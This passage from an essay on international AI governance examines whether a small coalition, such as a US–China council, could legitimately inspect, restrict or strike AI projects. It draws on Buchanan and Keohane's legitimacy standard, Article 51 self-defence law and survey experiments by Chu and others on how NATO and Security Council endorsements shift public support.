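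Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification and the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards. A body with broader legitimacy than any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

Ryan's two requirements can conflict. A council of the United States and China would get inspectors into the countries where most frontier development happens, which a coalition of democracies could not do, but it would exclude even more governments from making the rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Ryan cites as a system designed for rivals as well as friends, has broad membership but very unequal rights. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires every other member to do without such weapons.

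Ryan's argument rests on a more general principle from democratic theory, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken literally, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. The problem is obvious in AI enforcement, because an uncontrolled system could harm anyone.

A more workable version would match each government's say to the way a decision affects its people. Canada could have a right to appeal when inspectors refuse a training run in Toronto. A neighbour of the target could have a veto over missile strikes, because retaliation might hit its cities, but not over a chip embargo. An opinion article carried by Singapore Law Watch defends the UN's dialogue on AI governance more simply, because every country has a seat, which no club of powerful states can claim. But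 although a seat guarantees a country a hearing, it doesn't guarantee influence, as Luxembourg's early years in the EEC showed.

### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an institution is legitimate whenever states have agreed to it, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no moral authority to pass on. They argue that requiring every state's consent would protect weak countries only by giving "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from those acting within them.

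They give more weight to the consent of democracies but do not think it is enough. A poor democracy that would suffer serious harm by staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has hardly joined voluntarily. The same would be true of a country that signed an AI treaty because it would otherwise lose its chip supply. They also reject the demand that global institutions be democratic in the way a state can be, because there is no worldwide political community or electoral system that would allow it.

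Their own standard has several conditions. Democratic states should continue to consent after they sign. The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and it must act in line with its declared goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it and challenge its terms. These conditions are less demanding than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support.

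Preventing a catastrophe would be an enormous benefit, but it might not be enough for a council of two to meet Buchanan and Keohane's benefit condition, because they compare an institution with the feasible alternatives. If a council of fifteen could provide much more protection without great cost or delay, its availability would count against the smaller council. If both provided the same protection, the benefit condition would not favor either, and the case for the wider council would rest on consent and accountability. Scher and colleagues expect extra decision-makers to slow the revision of rules, so this moral dispute depends partly on how much protection a wider council would lose.

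The council would have trouble meeting the condition about conduct if it inspected warehouses in Brazil but its American member blocked every request concerning Nevada. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar criticism of the IMF, citing Stone's finding that it relaxed its lending rules for countries with powerful patrons. They also warn that an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people. Their example is the World Bank, which has answered mainly to its biggest donors. MIRI's technical body would likewise answer to the two governments that fund it and can veto its decisions, so stricter oversight by those governments would not help Canada.

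Secrecy is a harder problem. Buchanan and Keohane presume that institutions should be open and treat a persistent refusal to provide information as a warning sign. But an AI inspectorate that published everything could reveal how to build the system it was trying to prevent. It could instead publish its reasons and let trusted experts from outside the leading countries examine the sensitive evidence. Host governments would have good reason to insist on an arrangement like this, because UNSCOM's inspections became entangled with espionage.

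Buchanan and Keohane wrote mainly about institutions that cannot use force themselves. A coalition that claimed the right to bomb a data centre would be claiming much more authority than the WTO does, so their standard for legitimacy is best treated as a minimum for such a coalition.

### When waiting could be fatal

Defenders of a small coalition can appeal to an exception that Buchanan and Keohane allow. An institution that fails one or two of the conditions on rights, benefits and conduct might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it is sufficiently grim, and it has the means and the will to correct its faults. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone would say the situation is as grim as it could be. Canadians would benefit from preventing that outcome as much as Americans would. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related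 legal argument that neither scientific research nor national defence could justify AI development that led to human extinction.

A few members can also block a universal body. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international safety standards. China called for stronger regulatory frameworks, and the United States opposed a global regulatory body (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Even widespread concern can produce little binding law. The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, and treaty negotiations had recently suffered another setback when Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discussed them in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

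These are strong arguments for letting somebody act before everyone agrees. They justify action by middle powers better than action by the United States, because a government that opposes a global body cannot fairly use the lack of one to justify acting through a smaller body.

The claim that everyone benefits also assumes that governments agree about the danger. Dwan's interview describes sharp differences between the countries that lead AI development and those in the Global South. A government that doubted the risk of extinction would see a definite loss of computing power in return for an uncertain benefit. Even if it were wrong about the risk, it could reasonably ask to see the evidence.

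A coalition may have only hours to disable a data centre, but it usually has months to decide who may amend its treaty or to hear a university's appeal. The emergency argument therefore supports temporary powers better than permanent exclusion. MIRI's draft sets a thirty-day limit on unapproved emergency changes by the head of its technical body. A similar rule could make the council's special powers expire unless a majority of all parties renewed them. Otherwise, the two governments that gained power from the emergency would also decide when it ended.

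### Self-defence and the UN Charter

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how early that right begins. A strict reading requires an attack to have started. Many governments accept a somewhat wider right to stop an attack that is about to happen. They often cite an 1837 raid in which British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

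Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously.

Scher and colleagues base their Protective Actions on Article 51 and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive force. A supporter could say that the usual test of imminence suits armies gathering at a border, whereas a superintelligence might give no warning and might be unstoppable once it existed, so the last chance for self-defence could come during training.

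The main difficulty is that a training run is not an armed attack. Its developers may intend no harm, and experts may disagree about whether the model would be dangerous. If the wider right exists, every state has it, so China could invoke it against a laboratory in California as readily as the United States could against one in Shenzhen.

The precedents in MIRI's draft do not resolve this. The draft cites the Charter's Chapter VII, but that chapter gives the power to use force to the Security Council, not to individual states. It also cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, which show that states are willing to take such action but do not establish that it is legal. Goldston's *Trump has made the case for International Law* calls the American and Israeli strikes of 2026 illegal. It quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying that classifying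 those events under international law would have relatively little effect, but this remark about consequences does not make the strikes lawful.

In October 2026, a panel in London debated the risk of stretching self-defence to cover perceived future threats and stressed the factual basis of such claims, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026). An AI coalition would have particular trouble establishing the facts if only the attacker had seen the intelligence.

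A new treaty could not remove the problem. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in other agreements, and most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a rule that states cannot contract out of. The members of an AI treaty might be able to consent in advance to limited action on their own territory, though lawyers dispute whether that consent would survive an objection made when the action took place. A country outside the treaty would not have consented at all, so MIRI's clause declaring that Protective Actions are not aggression could not take away its rights.

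International law offers more support for measures short of force. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, points to states' duties to exercise due diligence, prevent harm across borders and protect life as grounds for coordinated action. If a government breached such a duty, the states it injured could suspend some of their own obligations towards it, but the breach would not entitle them to attack. An embargo would therefore be easier to justify than a missile strike. Clearer duties would make breaches easier to identify. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

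The law may not restrain a frightened government. A close parallel is solar geoengineering, in which one country might try to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. An article described alongside *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* argues that other states might see such a project as a threat to their security and consider using force, and that existing law would probably not stop them.

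Authorisation by the Security Council would be the clearest legal route to a strike, but any of its five permanent members could veto a strike on its own project. The Council also has no forces of its own. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recounts that American international lawyers discussed an international air force in 1944, but enthusiasm for one faded within months. The Charter instead calls for members to keep national air units available for joint action, but governments never concluded the agreements needed to provide them. The state that flew the aircraft would therefore keep much of the control, even in a lawful strike.

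### Why an endorsement changes minds

People may care about the Security Council's approval for reasons other than its legal authority. In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, Voeten (2005) observes that states act as if failing to get that approval would harm them. This is puzzling if legitimacy comes from law or morality, because the Council is a political body whose members pursue their own interests. Voeten argues that governments and citizens mostly want reassurance about the consequences of a war. They can infer from the major powers' agreement that an operation probably won't provoke a wider conflict, while a refusal gives other governments a common signal that a state has overstepped accepted limits.

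On this account, who supports an AI coalition matters more than how many do. Chinese approval of an American operation in a third country would greatly reduce the fear of war between the two powers, while approval from thirty small states would be much weaker evidence about that risk.

An endorsement can also help people judge their own leaders. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues combined American survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention. They treat an international institution's view as a second opinion, most useful to citizens who doubt the president's judgement. Stefano Recchia and Jonathan Chu's *Validating Threat* (2021) applies a related idea to counterterrorism coalitions, where approval may persuade the public that the threat is real. This could matter even more for AI, because voters can't see the dangerous abilities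 of a model in training the way they can see a burning city.

Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, offers a different explanation, based on identity. People want their country to act in ways its group will accept, so that group's approval matters most. For Americans considering a humanitarian war, that group is other liberal democracies, which NATO represents more clearly than the Security Council does.

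Chu tested this with surveys in which Americans read an invented news article about armed groups killing civilians in one of five countries, such as Chad or Yemen. In every version, the American government favoured intervention, but Chu randomly varied the positions of NATO and the Security Council. Chu then asked whether respondents supported sending the military. Because of the random assignment, differences between the groups should reflect the endorsements and not the respondents' existing opinions.

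| American sample | What changed in the article | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | NATO moved from opposition to approval while the Council opposed | +26.4 points |
| The same 1,000 | The Council also moved to approval | +4.3 points, not statistically significant |
| 408 people | NATO's approval, averaged over both Council positions | +15.7 points |
| The same 408 | The Council's approval, averaged over both NATO positions | +6 points |
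| 598 people | The United States, Canada and several European countries moved from opposition to approval, with no mention of NATO | +15.5 points |
| The same 598 | NATO and those countries moved together | +32.8 points |

The effects are large, but they are differences between approval and open opposition, so part of the 26.4 points may come from the absence of opposition. The comparisons don't show how the public reacts when NATO takes no position, which a coalition deciding whether to seek NATO's endorsement would also want to know.

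The Security Council result is also less conclusive than it looks. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, so the true effect in the first survey could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +11 points. Once NATO has approved, the Council's approval may add nothing or enough to matter in a close parliamentary vote.

Opinion polls from real crises show the same pattern as the experiments. Support was 53 per cent for intervention in Kosovo, which NATO approved and the Council did not, and 57 per cent in Bosnia, where both approved. But an endorsement evidently cannot make every intervention popular, since support was only 34 per cent for Haiti in 1994 despite the Council's approval, compared with 74 per cent for Somalia in 1992.

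Burden-sharing seems to explain only a small part of NATO's effect. Chu told some of a further 766 respondents what the operation would cost and how many lives it would save. NATO's approval raised support by 26.9 points among those given this information and by 25.7 among the rest. A separate analysis attributed 6.7 of the original 26.4 points to beliefs about America's reputation and 3.9 to the expectation that other countries would take part. These last two figures are weaker evidence because Chu did not randomly assign the beliefs. They still suggest that people value allied approval for more than the troops and money it might bring.

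### Whose approval, and from whom

Endorsements that increase Americans' support for an intervention do not have the same effect everywhere. Chu found similar effects on Japanese support for American interventions, and British members of parliament preferred an operation backed only by NATO to one backed only by the Security Council. In Egypt, neither body's endorsement had a significant effect, but the Arab League's did. An AI coalition led by democracies might therefore reassure voters in Japan and Britain but have little effect in Egypt. The effect of a joint council of the United States and China would be even harder to predict, since few people would see the two countries as a group they belonged to.

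These samples also exclude most of the people a worldwide AI treaty would bind, including those in China, India and Brazil. Governments also don't necessarily share their publics' views. In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, Binder and Heupel (2015) found that governments' assessments of the Council in General Assembly debates were more often negative than positive. An institution can therefore win the support of voters in a powerful country while frustrating governments that have little influence over it.

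In an experiment in Japan, published in 2015, Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda found that a government could increase foreign support for its military action by seeking the Council's approval, even when a permanent member blocked that approval. The public may be rewarding a sincere effort to consult, or discounting a veto it considers unfair. But a powerful state could exploit this reaction by consulting the Council after it had already decided to ignore the answer.

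Evidence that people accept a coalition does not establish that its rule is justified. Respondents may not know who made the decision, and those who approve may not be the people it burdens. Americans could overwhelmingly support inspections in Brazil without giving the coalition any right to conduct them. Public opinion is still relevant to justification in one way, because sustained opposition from citizens of member democracies would be evidence that they no longer consented.

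There is less evidence about real say than about endorsements. Brilé Anderson, Thomas Bernauer and Aya Kachi have studied whether pooling authority internationally affects how legitimate people think global governance is. Their subject is closer to the problem of nominal membership, though members with formal votes can still lack real control. *At What Cost?* connects American public support for international organisations to power and payments, which a government would also weigh before joining an AI coalition. Chu's experiments varied who gave approval and whether an institution or individual countries gave it, but not how much influence the approving members had over the plan.

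In opinion research on AI, support for a rule also does not establish acceptance of an enforcer. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, surveyed 2,000 American adults and reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Someone could hold either view and still object to Chinese inspectors in Nevada, a chip embargo on an ally or a strike on a foreign data centre.

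A direct test would describe the same AI operation to all respondents and vary two facts independently: whether the coalition had three members or thirty, and whether all of them approved the plan beforehand or two decided and told the others afterwards. If support were equally high in both thirty-member versions, a large membership would be persuasive even when most members had no say. If support were lower when respondents were told that two governments had decided, nominal members would add legitimacy only while the public misunderstood their role.

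Detecting a five-point difference between those two versions would take about 1,570 people in each, assuming that roughly half supported the operation and the researchers wanted an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect. With four versions, the survey would need nearly 6,300 respondents in each country. Researchers would need to include countries such as Canada and Brazil, whose people would live under the inspections without controlling them, because an American sample would show only what citizens of a country that ran the arrangement thought of it.
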